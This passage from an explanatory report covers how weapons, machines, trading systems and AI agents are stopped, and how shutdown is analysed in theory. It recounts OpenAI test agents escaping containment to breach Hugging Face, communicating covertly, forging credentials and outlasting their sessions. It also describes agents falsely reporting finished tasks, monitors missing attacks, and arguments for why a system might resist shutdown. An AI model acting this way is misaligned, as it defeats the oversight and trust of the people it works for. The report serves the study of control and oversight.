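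| Disarm or destroy itself | It is over the sea or empty land | Wreckage can kill people below, and the enemy can destroy weapons by jamming them |

This problem is older than radio-controlled weapons. A 1907 Hague convention banned floating contact mines unless they became harmless within an hour of leaving the control of whoever laid them. The 2012 version of Directive 3000.09 said that if a semi-autonomous weapon on an unmanned vehicle lost contact, it must not attack targets that a person had not already selected. The policy section of the 2023 version omits this rule and relies on the general requirement to stay within set limits or stop.

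A time limit still works when a drone loses its link to the operator. A drone flying at 150 km/h could be anywhere within 50 km after 20 minutes without contact. If it disarms itself after five minutes, it can travel no further than 12.5 km, and the area at risk is 16 times smaller. The drawback is that an enemy can disarm the drone by jamming its link for five minutes. Armies whose drones keep losing contact will want weapons that carry on without it, as Sparrow expected. In Ukraine, both sides have used software that keeps a drone on its operator's chosen target after the link drops.

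Whoever chooses the lost-link setting, whether a designer or a commander, decides in advance what the weapon will do when nobody can communicate with it. That person bears more responsibility for what it does then than an operator who has lost contact with it.

### The UN talks after November 2026

States have discussed autonomous weapons for more than ten years under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty with 128 members. Its review conference in Geneva ended on 21 November 2026 without agreeing to negotiate a binding treaty. Instead, an expert group will write an "instrument" by 2028 and recommend whether it should be binding, according to JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026). This is a small step forward, because the group's previous task was only to draft elements for such a text.

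Decisions require consensus, which gives every member a veto. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) describes how the majority weakened its proposal during the last night. Russia reportedly still objected to the words "negotiate" and "prohibitions and restrictions". By 3:30 a.m. "negotiate" had become "elaborate" and the prohibitions were gone. Løvold openly favours a treaty and relies partly on what delegates said about closed meetings, but the adopted wording is consistent with his account.

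Russia argues that existing law covers autonomous weapons. The United States wanted a non-binding text, which states could apply without ratifying and revise as technology changed. It also argued that autonomous functions can reduce the danger to civilians and that nobody had shown a need for new legal limits. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama wanted a draft protocol within a year. The International Committee of the Red Cross wants to ban unpredictable autonomous weapons and those that target people, and to restrict the rest.

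日本時事新聞's *自律型兵器、法的拘束力ある規制の交渉入りに合意できず* (2026) reports that the UN General Assembly's disarmament committee voted 163 to 5 in October to call for negotiations. The United States, Russia, Israel, North Korea and Belarus voted against, and China abstained. But the committee cannot impose a treaty, and a protocol binds only the states that join it.

The conference endorsed some principles that the expert group had agreed in September. According to 日本時事新聞's summary, responsibility for the use of these weapons cannot pass to a machine. States should keep the weapons under a responsible human chain of command, limit their targets, duration and area, and make it possible to deactivate them where feasible.

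American and Russian diplomats had removed stronger safeguards from that text, including a requirement that people review targets chosen by AI, according to a Washington Post investigation summarised in IANS's *US, Russia weaken UN killer-AI safeguards* (2026). 谭 adds that they also cut language requiring the weapons to work predictably and reliably. Without those requirements, a commander can more easily claim that nobody could have foreseen a bad strike. Because deactivation is expected only "where feasible", a state could also argue that the principle does not apply to a weapon whose link the enemy has jammed.

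## How are physical machines and trading systems stopped?

A factory robot usually has somebody nearby who can press a stop button, unlike a drone that has lost its radio link. Engineers still have to decide what the button does. Cutting the power can be unsafe because a heavy arm may then drop its load, and a spinning drum will keep turning until friction stops it.

### Three ways to stop a machine

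IEC 60204-1, an international standard for the electrical equipment of machines, defines three stop categories:

| Category | What happens | Example of a suitable use | Main danger |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Power to the motors goes off at once | A small conveyor that halts quickly by itself | Heavy parts coast or fall |
| 1 | The motors slow the machine to a halt, then the power goes off | A large spinning drum | Braking fails if the controls are faulty |
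| 2 | The motors bring the machine to a halt and the power stays on | A lifting arm that must hold its load between movements | A fault can start it moving again |

Schneider Electric, which makes industrial controls, describes category 0 as an uncontrolled stop. Suppose a drum takes 60 seconds to coast to rest when a category 0 stop cuts its power, but only four seconds when its motor brakes it in a category 1 stop. A worker whose sleeve is caught in the drum is much better off with category 1, as long as the motor's controls still work. If those controls caused the emergency, it is safer to cut the power at once.

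ISO 13850, the standard for emergency stops, allows only categories 0 and 1, because category 2 leaves the motors powered while someone may be reaching into the machine. Perez quotes its rules that a single human action must trigger the stop and that the stop must override all other functions. The button must stay down once pressed, and releasing it must not restart the machine. Restarting requires a separate command. According to iTeh Standards' *Safety of machinery*, the button should be red on a yellow background where practicable. Long conveyors may have a pull rope instead.

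An emergency stop button helps only if somebody notices the danger and can reach the button. Motor Control Warehouse's *Implementing Emergency Stop Systems* therefore treats the emergency stop as a backup rather than a main way of reducing risk. A guard that keeps sleeves away from a machine's drum reduces risk more.

### Stops that nobody has to press

A dead man's switch stops a machine when its operator lets go. A train driver, for example, may have to hold down a pedal so that the brakes come on if the driver collapses. At Waterfall, Australia, in 2003, a driver had a heart attack, but the weight of his legs probably kept the pedal down. The train left the rails on a bend, killing him and six passengers. Many trains now also have a vigilance device, which brakes the train unless the driver responds to it at intervals.

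The hand-held controller of an industrial robot often has a three-position switch. The robot moves only while the person holds the switch in the middle position, so it stops if they let go or squeeze hard. The switch is designed this way because frightened people may clench their hands instead of letting go.

A watchdog timer checks that a program is still running. The program has to reset the timer at short intervals. If the program freezes, the timer runs out and restarts the computer or brings the machine to a safe state. With a half-second timer, a delivery robot travelling at 1.5 metres a second could go up to 0.75 metres between its software freezing and the robot starting to brake. A watchdog timer may not detect software that is running but doing the wrong thing, because that software still resets the timer.

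An interlock prevents a dangerous combination of conditions. A microwave oven won't run with its door open, and a caged robot stops when someone opens the gate. Interlocks work best when they don't depend on the software that might fail. The manufacturer of the Therac-25, a radiotherapy machine that gave patients overdoses, had replaced the hardware interlocks of earlier models with software checks.

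### When cutting the power is dangerous

A fail-safe machine ends up in a safe state when it breaks or loses power. In a lift, springs press the brake closed and electricity holds it open, so a power cut leaves the passengers stuck but does not let them fall.

Perez describes how shutting down a locomotive led to the 2013 rail disaster in Lac-Mégantic, Quebec. The engineer parked a freight train carrying 7.7 million litres of crude oil on a slope and set too few hand brakes to hold it. The train therefore also relied on air brakes, which needed a running locomotive to maintain their pressure. That night the locomotive caught fire, and firefighters shut it down, as railway instructions directed. The air leaked away, and the train rolled into the town, killing 47 people and destroying the town centre. Regulators responded with new rules on how to secure parked trains.

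Other machines have to keep going after a fault. An airliner that loses one engine flies on with the other until it can land. Engineers call this fail-operational design if the machine keeps its essential functions, and degraded operation if it continues with reduced speed or abilities. Both require enough working equipment. The machine also has to identify the fault correctly, because the type of fault determines whether it should continue or stop.

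Driverless cars face this choice after a collision. On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a robotaxi run by Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary. The robotaxi braked, hit her and stopped. It then tried to pull over and dragged her about 20 feet, reaching about 7 mph, according to California's Department of Motor Vehicles. According to Cruise's recall notice to the federal safety regulator, the software had mistaken the impact for a side collision. The car was supposed to clear the traffic lane after a side collision.

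Pulling over is often sensible, since a car stopped in traffic can cause another crash. In this case, the software misidentified the accident and chose a response that would have been reasonable for a different one. Cruise recalled 950 cars to change how they behaved after a crash. The department suspended Cruise's driverless permits, saying among other things that the company had not initially disclosed the car's second movement. Cruise disputed that claim. In 2024 Cruise admitted giving federal investigators a false report that left out the dragging, and agreed to pay a $500,000 fine.

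A stricter rule would keep a car stopped after any collision until a person released it. That would have prevented the pedestrian from being dragged, but it would also leave cars blocking the road after minor bumps and require enough people to release them.

### The San Francisco blackout

Self-driving cars that wait for a person's confirmation can be delayed when many ask at once, as Waymo's robotaxis were in San Francisco. On 20 December 2025, a substation fire cut power to nearly a third of the city, and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo's cars treat a dark light as a four-way stop, but sometimes ask a remote worker to confirm that it is safe to go, and wait for the answer. They crossed more than 7,000 dark lights that day, according to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025). From about 5 p.m., however, they sent far more requests than usual and had to wait longer for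 replies.

Even a modest excess of requests can cause long delays. Suppose 25 requests arrive each minute and the staff can answer 20. After half an hour, 150 cars are waiting, and the last in the queue will wait seven and a half minutes. The cars may block a junction while they wait.

Waymo (2026) told California's utilities regulator that 829 of its cars had operated in the affected area between noon and 11 p.m. and had made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more. After more than 96% of these stops, the car drove on by itself. Some of the stops had other causes, such as ordinary congestion. SFCTA, the county's transportation authority, wrote that over 1,500 robotaxis had stalled, but it seems to have confused the number of stops with the number of cars. SFCTA also reported that staff had to retrieve cars manually in at least 63 instances.

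*Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026) reports 42 separate incidents involving driverless cars, compared with six on the previous Saturday. One stationary Waymo car delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes. Emergency dispatchers called the company's hotline 31 times, and one dispatcher spent 53 minutes on the line, mostly on hold. The city says its records undercount the problem because its staff gave priority to the emergency.

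Waymo suspended its ride service at about 5:55 p.m., but reports to the city peaked between 6 and 8 p.m. Refusing new passengers did not move the cars already stuck in the road. Stanford CIS points out that some robotaxis were blocking others, so somebody might have had to move them in a particular order. That is difficult if the software and the remote staff treat each car separately.

Waymo has since added an alert for sudden surges in requests about traffic lights that have gone dark. It can also now tell its cars that an area has lost power, so that they ask for help less often. According to SFCTA, Waymo declined at a public hearing to disclose its ratio of remote operators to cars. Without that ratio, outsiders cannot judge how large a surge the staff could handle.

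The changes also address only one cause of stalled cars. *San Francisco seeks tougher robotaxi rules after Waymo meltdown* (ABC7 San Francisco, 2026) reports that the mayor asked for statewide standards after Waymo cars contributed to gridlock on 4 July. In November, Waymo paused its San Francisco service after several cars got stuck on flooded streets (Campbell, *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck*, 2026). That same week, California's Department of Motor Vehicles ordered Waymo to stop using freeways after its cars had trouble in construction zones (KTVU, *Waymo ordered to stop driving on California freeways due to 'imminent hazard'*, 2026). A partial stop like this removes one danger without shutting down the whole service.

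### Escalators, process plants and railways

Perez distinguishes four types of stop. An escalator has a simple stop, because anyone can see the danger, anyone may press the button, and stopping is generally safe. Even an escalator may need to stop at two speeds. On Washington's Metro in 1989, an ordinary stop brought the steps gently to rest within 60 inches. An emergency stop takes effect immediately, which can make riders fall.

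A process plant, such as a refinery, has to shut down in sequence, because stopping abruptly could release hot or reactive material. Trained operators follow written steps in order. If they don't respond to an alarm, an automatic system can close valves when a sensor reading crosses a set limit. Relief valves and physical barriers add protection. Plants often design the automatic system so that losing power or a signal also moves the process towards its safe state.

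Safety shutdown systems can be attacked. In 2017 investigators found malware that could reprogram the safety controllers at a Saudi petrochemical plant. They discovered it only because it had accidentally triggered a shutdown. People can also misread a correct warning. In 2014, staff at DuPont's plant in La Porte, Texas, attributed high-pressure alarms to a familiar condensation problem. The actual cause was liquid methyl mercaptan, a toxic chemical whose release killed four workers.

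Railways need a stop that reaches other trains, because a halted train is in the path of the next one. The Metropolitan Railway's rules of 1898 told the guard of a stranded train to walk back at least three-quarters of a mile, unless he reached a signal box sooner, and clip small explosive charges to the rail. A driver who ran over one had to stop, and if no further signal followed, he had to assume there was danger. Today a crew can clip a wire across the rails, which makes the signalling system register a train there and turn the signals behind it to danger.

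A passenger alarm on a modern train may not stop it immediately. If someone pulls the alarm at a platform, the brakes come on, but between stations the driver can continue to the next platform, where people can get out safely. The design works only if passengers know that someone has heard them. When smoke filled a carriage at Holland Park station in London in 2013, passengers pulled the alarm, saw little or no response, and about thirteen of them climbed out onto the track.

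Perez's fourth type, the distributed stop, is for AI agents whose work spans systems that different companies control. A robotaxi fleet is closer to a railway. In the blackout, waiting might have been right for a single Waymo car, but together the cars blocked streets.

### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

A trading program can do great damage before anyone understands what is wrong. On 1 August 2012, the American broker Knight Capital lost more than $460 million because of an error in the software that sent its orders to stock exchanges. The US Securities and Exchange Commission's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) reconstructs the events.

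Knight had installed new code on its servers, but a technician missed one of the eight. That server still held a function that Knight had stopped using in 2003. The function had once counted the shares it traded and stopped when an order was complete, but Knight moved the counting elsewhere in 2005 and didn't retest the function. The new code reused the signal that had switched on the old function. When customers' orders reached the eighth server with that signal, it kept sending orders to the market without checking whether it had bought or sold enough.

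Knight's system turned 212 customer orders into more than 4 million trades in 45 minutes. Knight ended up with unwanted positions of about $3.5 billion in shares it had bought and $3.15 billion in shares it had sold without owning them.

Before the market opened, Knight's computers had sent staff 97 emails that named the old function. Nobody acted on them, because Knight had not designed them as alerts. When trading began, senior staff saw a large position building up in one account but could not quickly tell where it came from. Their monitoring tool didn't display the account's limit or sound an alarm, and it became inaccurate when trading was heavy.

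Knight had no clear guidance on when to disconnect a faulty system, so its technicians looked for the cause while it kept sending orders. They guessed that the new code was to blame and removed it from the seven servers that were working correctly, so those servers began to run the old function too. Yet Knight already had automatic shutdowns for some strategies in another part of its business.

A watchdog timer that checked only whether the program was running would probably not have helped, because the router was still running, and very fast. Knight needed a check on the router's output, such as a comparison between the orders entering and leaving it.

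### What a delay costs

If a system loses money at a steady rate, the cost of a failure depends on how long people take to stop it:

**loss = rate of loss × (time to detect + time to decide + time to act + time to come to rest)**

Knight lost about $460 million in 45 minutes, an average of roughly $10.2 million a minute. If its staff had taken one minute to notice the problem, two to decide and one to disconnect the router, and outstanding orders had taken one more to clear, Knight would have lost about $51 million at that rate, $409 million less than it did.

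A five-minute failure would probably have cost even less. The attempted repair made the problem worse, so Knight probably lost less in the early minutes than in the later ones. It would also have had a smaller position to sell, and smaller positions are usually easier to sell without moving the price.

Most of the 45 minutes went on diagnosis and a failed repair. Senior staff noticed the position around the time the market opened, so faster detection alone would not have saved much time. A rule to disconnect first and investigate afterwards would have shortened the diagnosis and repair, although it would sometimes halt legitimate trading.

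An automatic limit could have stopped the trading much faster. The account that held the unwanted shares had a $2 million limit, but Knight had not connected that limit to any system that could block orders. Knight built up positions worth $6.65 billion in 45 minutes, or about $2.5 million a second, so at that average rate the account would have passed its limit in less than a second.

For vehicles, the same delays add to the stopping distance. A car travelling at 10 metres a second (36 km/h) covers 5 metres if its computer takes half a second to detect an obstacle and start braking. If it then slows by 5 metres per second every second, it needs another 10 metres to stop. If a remote operator took three seconds to react, the car would travel 30 metres before it started braking. Remote staff can therefore help a car that is already stationary, but they are poorly suited to stopping a moving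 one in an emergency.

### Stops that trading rules require

The United States already had a rule against failures like Knight's. Since 2011, Rule 15c3-5 has required brokers with direct access to a market to block orders that would exceed preset credit or capital limits and orders that are clearly erroneous or duplicated. Brokers must review these controls regularly, and the chief executive must certify them every year. In March 2012, Knight's chief executive certified only that the firm had "processes" to comply. According to SEC (2013), Knight paid $12 million to settle the first case under the rule, without admitting or denying the findings.

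Since 2018, European Union rules have required firms that trade by algorithm to have a "kill functionality" that can immediately cancel any or all of their unexecuted orders on every trading venue. Firms must also set limits on the price, value and volume of orders before sending them, and their monitoring systems must raise alerts within five seconds of a relevant event. These rules address how quickly firms can detect a problem and act on it, but someone may still have to decide whether an alert justifies a halt.

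Exchanges can halt trading for everyone at once. In the United States, a 7% fall in the S&P 500 share index during most of the trading day pauses the whole market for 15 minutes. This rule would not have stopped Knight, whose orders distorted the prices of particular shares.

Cancelling unexecuted orders would not have been enough for Knight either. Its router was still sending new orders, so staff had to block those too. Cancelling orders also could not reverse completed trades, which left Knight with billions of dollars of shares to sell or buy back.

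## How can AI agents and models in data centres be stopped?

Knight's staff had to deal with eight servers in one company, whereas an AI agent may run on a rented machine, send requests to a model in another company's data centre, and act through a dozen outside services. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* says there is no single plug to pull. If somebody switches off one server, the work can continue on others.

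### From one action to the chip

Suppose a furniture shop uses an AI agent to order stock, and the agent starts ordering hundreds of sofas that nobody wants. People could intervene at nine points, from narrowest to widest:

| Where the stop acts | Who holds it | What it halts | What keeps running |
|---|---|---|---|
| One action | The shop, if its software checks each step | One order | The agent, which may try another supplier |
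| A session | The operator | The current run | Other sessions and scheduled tasks |
| The agent | The operator or the shop | All the agent's sessions | Other agents it gave work to, and programs it started |
| Its credentials | Whoever issued them | Access to the accounts they open | The agent, with any other logins it has |
| Its network access | Whoever runs the network | Contact with outside systems | The agent on its own machine, and orders already sent |
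| A user account | The company providing the service | Every agent under that account | The shop's accounts with other companies |
| The running of the model | The company hosting the model | Every agent that relies on that host | Agents on other models, and copies of the model elsewhere |
| The computing cluster | The data-centre or cloud company | Everything on those machines, including unrelated work | Copies in other data centres |
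| The chip | Under current proposals, whoever issues its licence | All work on chips without a valid licence | Chips that don't need a licence |

The narrow stops do the least collateral damage, but they are easy to get wrong. If the shop's manager ends the session at noon, the agent may start again by 12:30. OpenClaw, the open-source software on which Shapira and colleagues ran their agents, wakes an agent every 30 minutes by default to work through a checklist. It can also start tasks at set times. The manager therefore has to stop the program that wakes the agent, or the machine that program runs on. The supplier's order list is better evidence that the agent has stopped than the agent's own answer. In several of the cases that Shapira and colleagues describe, an agent reported that it had finished a task when it had not.

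MuleSoft, a subsidiary of the software company Salesforce, sells a product called Agent Kill Switch. According to Axios, an operator can use it to halt a single request, a session, an agent or a whole company account, mainly by blocking the credentials the agent needs. The shop's agent could keep generating orders, but the supplier's system would refuse them. MuleSoft says the block holds even if the agent tries to evade it.

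Revoking an agent's credentials can stop it immediately only if the services it uses check whether a credential is still valid. Many services issue an access token, a digital pass that works until it expires. If a shop's agent has a token that lasts an hour and the shop revokes it after ten minutes, a supplier that checks only the expiry time will accept the agent's orders for another 50 minutes. Revocation also fails if the agent can create new credentials for itself.

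Stopping a model affects far more users than stopping a single agent. On 12 June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from two of its models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Perez recounts that Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew both models from everyone. It restored access in stages, finishing on 1 July. A company whose agents relied on Fable 5 lost the model even if those agents had done nothing wrong, but it could switch to another, such as one of the Chinese models with downloadable weights, which remained available.

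Stopping an agent at one point may leave its activity running at another, so Perez proposes that wherever somebody can stop an agent, there should be a legal duty to maintain that ability. He would add emergency authority over the underlying infrastructure, such as cloud computing. The company running a cluster can cut off an agent whose owner is unknown or unreachable, but it may know nothing about what the agent is doing, and the shutdown may also take down a hospital's records.

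### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, agents run by OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, did a great deal of damage before the company knew about it. Between 11 and 13 July, they broke into part of the production systems of Hugging Face, a platform where people share AI models and datasets. OpenAI was running a test called ExploitGym to measure how well its models could exploit software flaws, and had turned off some of the usual safeguards so that the results would show the models' full ability.

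Hugging Face detected the intrusion with a system that uses a language model to sort security alerts. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes how staff closed the flaws, removed the intruder, rebuilt the affected machines and replaced stolen credentials. The company ended the attack two days after detecting it, according to a Wall Street Journal account relayed in Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI took ten days to tell Hugging Face*. When it published its disclosure on 16 July, it knew that AI agents were responsible but not whose they were.

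The attack may have slowed partly for reasons other than Hugging Face's defence. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) found that activity fell sharply by the morning of 12 July. By then, many of the agents' runs had ended, including those of all the main coordinators the researchers identified, and the attack had not produced what the agents were looking for.

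OpenAI learned of the attack from Hugging Face's announcement. On 17 July it contacted Hugging Face as an ordinary customer to ask whether the intruder had reached any OpenAI data. OpenAI's technical report says that an alert on 19 July about its own research systems led it to investigate. The next day its staff found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored on an outside service, and Hugging Face confirmed the match. The source of the attack was unknown for nine days after the break-in began and four days after the public announcement.

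When OpenAI (2026) disclosed its part on 21 July, it credited Hugging Face with detecting and stopping the activity there, but added that its security team had discovered the anomalous activity internally. This wording makes OpenAI's detection sound more useful than it was. *Reuters: OpenAI Agent Hacked Hugging Face for Days* (Paganini, 2026), citing Reuters, reports that OpenAI noticed only well after Hugging Face had contained the threat and the FBI had been alerted.

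OpenAI had several earlier chances to intervene. In late May an internal team saw an agent using an improvised message board that let agents communicate without permission. The team also saw agents reaching the internet when they were not allowed to. On 27 June a security tool raised an alert, which responders traced to an ExploitGym run, but on-call staff advised that stopping the run was unnecessary. On 5 July, after heavy agent traffic had knocked out a shared server, OpenAI took the server offline and revoked the agents' credentials, but the leaders handling the response did not understand the message board's significance. Testing resumed on 7 July, and by the end of the next day the agents had a new message board and internet access again.

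Rebuilding the server in July erased the agents' messages, but it did not remove any habits stored in the main model's weights. Part of that model's training had taken place while the old board existed. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that unauthorised communication between agents became more common during a training run that contributed to the model.

Once OpenAI knew what had happened, it used stops at several layers:

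| Date in July | What OpenAI stopped |
|---|---|
| 20 | Six programs that agents had started, 22 administrator accounts they had created, and 311 storage areas they had used for messages |
| 20 | The ExploitGym test, which it blocked from running at all |
| 20 | Outbound network access from the machines on which it ran agents for research |
| 23 | All reported work using the family of research models involved, whose weights it locked |
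| 25 | All training and use of the main model and of models derived from it |
| 29 | One more saved version from the same family, which it had missed |

OpenAI owned the models, designed the tests and controlled the research systems, yet it took ten days after the 19 July alert to find and shut down the last copy. The shop in the earlier example would have to ask several other companies to act.

### What the investigations concluded about control

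OpenAI concluded that some early signals could have triggered an earlier response, and that no single security control should be treated as fully reliable. It recommends overlapping, independent controls so that one flaw does not expose the whole system. It also found that it had not applied its existing AI monitors to these tests, though it already used them to read the reasoning that many of its models write before acting.

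According to Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026), AI companies can no longer guarantee that agents will stay inside their test environments, and researchers think better security controls alone will not prevent similar incidents. Some security specialists instead emphasise inadequate controls. Jake Williams, quoted by Tom's Hardware, called the escape a control failure, arguing that a properly contained model could not have done what these models did. Both views can be right, since more capable models make containment harder and OpenAI's containment had known problems before the attack.

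In *Don't Let 'Misaligned' and 'Rogue' Agents Obscure Corporate Accountability*, Nguyen, Meyer and colleagues (2026) argue that the agents should not be called "rogue" because the word draws attention away from how the company designed the tests and what its managers decided. The 27 June alert supports their argument, since people looked at the activity and let it continue. By early November, a US Senate subcommittee, the Federal Trade Commission and several state attorneys general had opened inquiries. California, which had already served OpenAI with a subpoena, sued the company on 16 November.

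Outside investigators have not examined those decisions as closely as the agents' behaviour. Wijk and colleagues, from the research organisations METR and Redwood Research, spent six days at OpenAI and read many of the agents' records. They found that about 1,200 agents had used the message board and about 700 had joined the attack. But Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI asked them to look only at 7 to 13 July, and that OpenAI's investigation process was outside their scope. OpenAI's own account is therefore the fullest public explanation of why nobody stopped the tests in June.

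### OpenAI's new stop procedures

OpenAI now requires AI monitoring of a model's written reasoning whenever the model has tools during trial-and-error training or tests and is at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models in the attack. For the more capable Astra models, the requirement covers all internal and external use with tools. The target is for the monitors to notify security and research staff within 30 minutes after concerning activity is discovered. The most severe alerts page staff at any hour, and those staff may end the experiment.

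Once paged, staff have half an hour to show that an alert is false, and OpenAI expects them to pause the agents' work if they can't. On 27 June, the default was to let the test continue unless staff had a reason to stop it. OpenAI is also writing clearer rules on who can stop a run and who can approve restarting it. The restart rules matter because the tests had resumed two days after the July repair.

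Software agents can still do a lot in half an hour. The agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in just over five days, an average of more than 500 an hour. At that rate, they could exchange another 250 in the half hour people spent considering an alert. OpenAI is therefore building a system that ends a test automatically if the staff it pages do not respond within a short period, much as a vigilance device stops a train if the driver does not respond. OpenAI is also developing a tool to halt tests across the company by type of task, agent or test, and says it eventually aims to make shutdown fully autonomous for severe problems.

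All of this depends on the monitor raising an alert. OpenAI says its current system would have paged staff more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. That is encouraging, but OpenAI had improved its monitoring with hindsight from this incident, and the next failure may look different. Axios reports that when Anthropic tested its monitoring of Claude Opus 4.6, an older model, with 40 simulated attacks, the monitor missed the same 20 in all ten trials and caught only eight every time.

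Pausing an agent whenever staff are unsure will sometimes halt harmless research, and staff who see many false alarms may start dismissing them quickly. Like the Patriot crews, they need evidence beyond the alert, such as a record of what the agent has done and which systems it has reached.

### Chips that need a licence

In 2024 the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a think tank in Washington, proposed that AI chips should run only with a valid operating licence. In one version, the licence is a small file with an expiry date and the issuer's digital signature. A protected part of the chip checks both, and disables the chip if the signature is invalid or the licence has expired. A regulator could then stop a data centre's AI chips by declining to renew their licences, whatever model they were running.

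How quickly an issuer can stop chips by refusing to renew their licences depends on how long each licence lasts. Suppose licences last 30 days and their expiry dates are spread evenly. If the issuer stops renewing them today, half the chips will still be running after 15 days. Licences that last an hour would stop the chips much faster, but a fault in the issuer's computers could then shut down every licensed data centre within an hour.

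The licence was still a proposal when Axios reviewed kill switches after the Hugging Face incident. Versions of the technology exist, but CNAS says they would need hardening against sophisticated attempts to bypass them. Countries with access to the chips would also have to coordinate to ensure that every cutting-edge AI chip contained the mechanism. Chips already in use without it would keep working. The less ambitious Chip Security Act, which members of the US Congress introduced in May 2025, would have required a way to verify where exported AI chips are. This could help to catch smugglers but would not turn a chip off.

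The main security objection is that attackers could use the switch. Nvidia, the largest maker of AI chips, argued in August 2025 that kill switches built into chips would be a gift to hackers and hostile states. An attacker who blocked licence renewals could shut down chips that ought to keep running. Stealing the issuer's signing key would let an attacker license chips that a regulator wanted to stop. Such a theft is realistic, because OpenAI's agents obtained a signing key from one of OpenAI's own servers in July 2026 and used it to forge administrator credentials.

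An issuer could protect its key by keeping it offline and requiring several people to approve its use. This is practical for monthly licences but not for hourly ones, because issuing those would keep the key in constant use. So the licences that would stop a dangerous system fastest are also the hardest to secure. A monthly licence could help enforce a long-term ban on a data centre, but it would be too slow to stop a three-day attack.

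### Copies, damage and other agents

Nobody can recall model weights once other people have copies. Hugging Face benefited from this during the attack. It first asked commercial models to analyse its records of the intrusion, but the providers' safeguards blocked the requests because the records contained real attack commands. Hugging Face then used its own machines to run GLM-5.2, a model whose weights the Chinese company Z.ai had released. Z.ai could not switch off that copy, and it could not have switched off a copy run by an attacker either.

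A developer can take down the download page for an open model or publish a safer version, but people who have the old one can keep using it. A cloud company can cut off customers who run the model on rented machines. If users own the hardware, the remaining ways to stop them are mostly physical, such as cutting the power or seizing the computers. OpenAI could restrict access to its research model because it had never released the weights.

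Stopping an agent does not undo what it has already done. The agents downloaded four private code repositories from Hugging Face. Inside OpenAI, they could read 956 stored secrets, such as passwords and access keys, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). A company can replace a stolen password so that it no longer works, but it cannot make copied code unusable.

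Other agents may also carry on the work after one is stopped. Wijk and colleagues found that over 90% of the 533 agents active on the message board during the attack quickly joined in. New agents could use tools and discoveries that earlier ones had posted, so ending one agent's run did not remove its contribution. Some agents had set up automatic messages that would reach the others after their own runs had finished.

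In a separate test on 19 July, agents running on a different OpenAI model found key material that earlier agents had left on a server and used it to create a new administrator credential. After stopping an agent, responders therefore have to find the messages, keys and programs it left behind, save copies as evidence, and remove the originals before letting other agents use the same systems.

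## Would a capable AI system allow itself to be switched off?

An escalator stops when someone presses its stop button, but an AI agent that can tell a shutdown is coming might try to prevent it. Perez thinks this, rather than scale, is what is new about stopping such systems. He says engineers have made real progress on the problem but finds no robust solution yet.

### Why a machine might avoid its off switch

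A robot that has to fetch coffee will fail if somebody switches it off on the way. If it can work that out, it has a reason to stay on, even though nobody gave it a survival instinct. *Shutdown Safety Valves for Advanced AI* (Conitzer, 2026) quotes the computer scientist Stuart Russell, who argues that almost any definite goal has this effect, including curing cancer and calculating the digits of pi. Philosophers call the general idea instrumental convergence, because systems with very different final goals have reason to take some of the same steps towards them.

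Some goals give an AI system a reason to get itself switched off. Suppose engineers penalise a delivery robot for every collision but forget to reward deliveries. The robot would score best when it is off. It would be useless, and it might also be dangerous if misbehaving were the quickest way to make someone press the off switch.

Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, objects that a system may have many goals at once. Staying on helps it fetch the coffee, but if it also gives weight to what people want, a request to stop may count for more. The argument therefore needs a further premise about which goals a system has and how it weighs them. It needs an even stronger premise to show that systems would resist shutdown when about to cause a catastrophe, since a catastrophe would also set back many goals.

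Victoria Krakovna and Janos Kramar gave a mathematical version of the argument in 2023. They assume that an agent is equally likely to come out of training with any set of goals that would have produced the best behaviour in training. In a new situation where shutdown is one option among many, few of those sets would lead the agent to choose it. Thorstad rejects the assumption. Someone who has learned not to steal a garden snake is unlikely to steal an albino one, and AI models also apply what they learned in training to new cases. But they do so imperfectly, so only testing can show whether they would carry over a lesson about shutdown.

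### The off-switch game

In *The Off-Switch Game*, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) asked when a machine would have a reason to leave its off switch alone. Their machine is trying to do what a person wants but is unsure what that is. It is considering an action whose value to the person, *U*, may be positive or negative. It can act at once, bypassing the switch; switch itself off, which is worth 0; or propose the action and wait for the person to allow it or switch the machine off.

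Acting at once is worth E[*U*], the probability-weighted average of *U*. A rational person allows the action only when *U* is positive, so waiting for that person to decide is worth E[max(*U*, 0)]. Since max(*U*, 0) is never lower than *U* or 0, waiting is never worse than acting at once or switching off (worth 0).

Suppose the machine thinks *U* is +10 with probability 0.6 and −10 with probability 0.4:

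- Acting is worth 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × (−10) = 2.
- Switching off is worth 0.
- Waiting is worth 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6.

The action has a 0.4 probability of being bad, with a payoff of -10. The person would block it in that case, so waiting gives the machine an expected payoff 4 higher than acting. The machine benefits from the switch because the person has information the machine lacks.

People make mistakes, though. If the person chooses wrongly with probability ε, whether the action is good or bad, waiting is worth 0.6 × 10 × (1 − ε) + 0.4 × (−10) × ε, or 6 − 10ε. That beats acting only when ε is below 0.4. If the person tosses a coin, waiting is worth 1, so the machine does better by acting.

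A machine that is certain of *U* gains nothing by waiting. If the action is worth +10, acting gives 10 and waiting gives 10 − 10ε, where ε is the chance that the person errs, so any chance of human error makes waiting worse. A machine that is 99% sure gets 9.8 from acting and 9.9 − 10ε from waiting, so it should wait only if the person errs less than 1% of the time. In this example, a machine that favours acting should defer only when it thinks the person is less likely to be wrong than it is. If its confidence is justified, little is lost when it doesn't defer. But people most need the switch when a machine is confident and mistaken, which is also when it has the least reason to let them use it.

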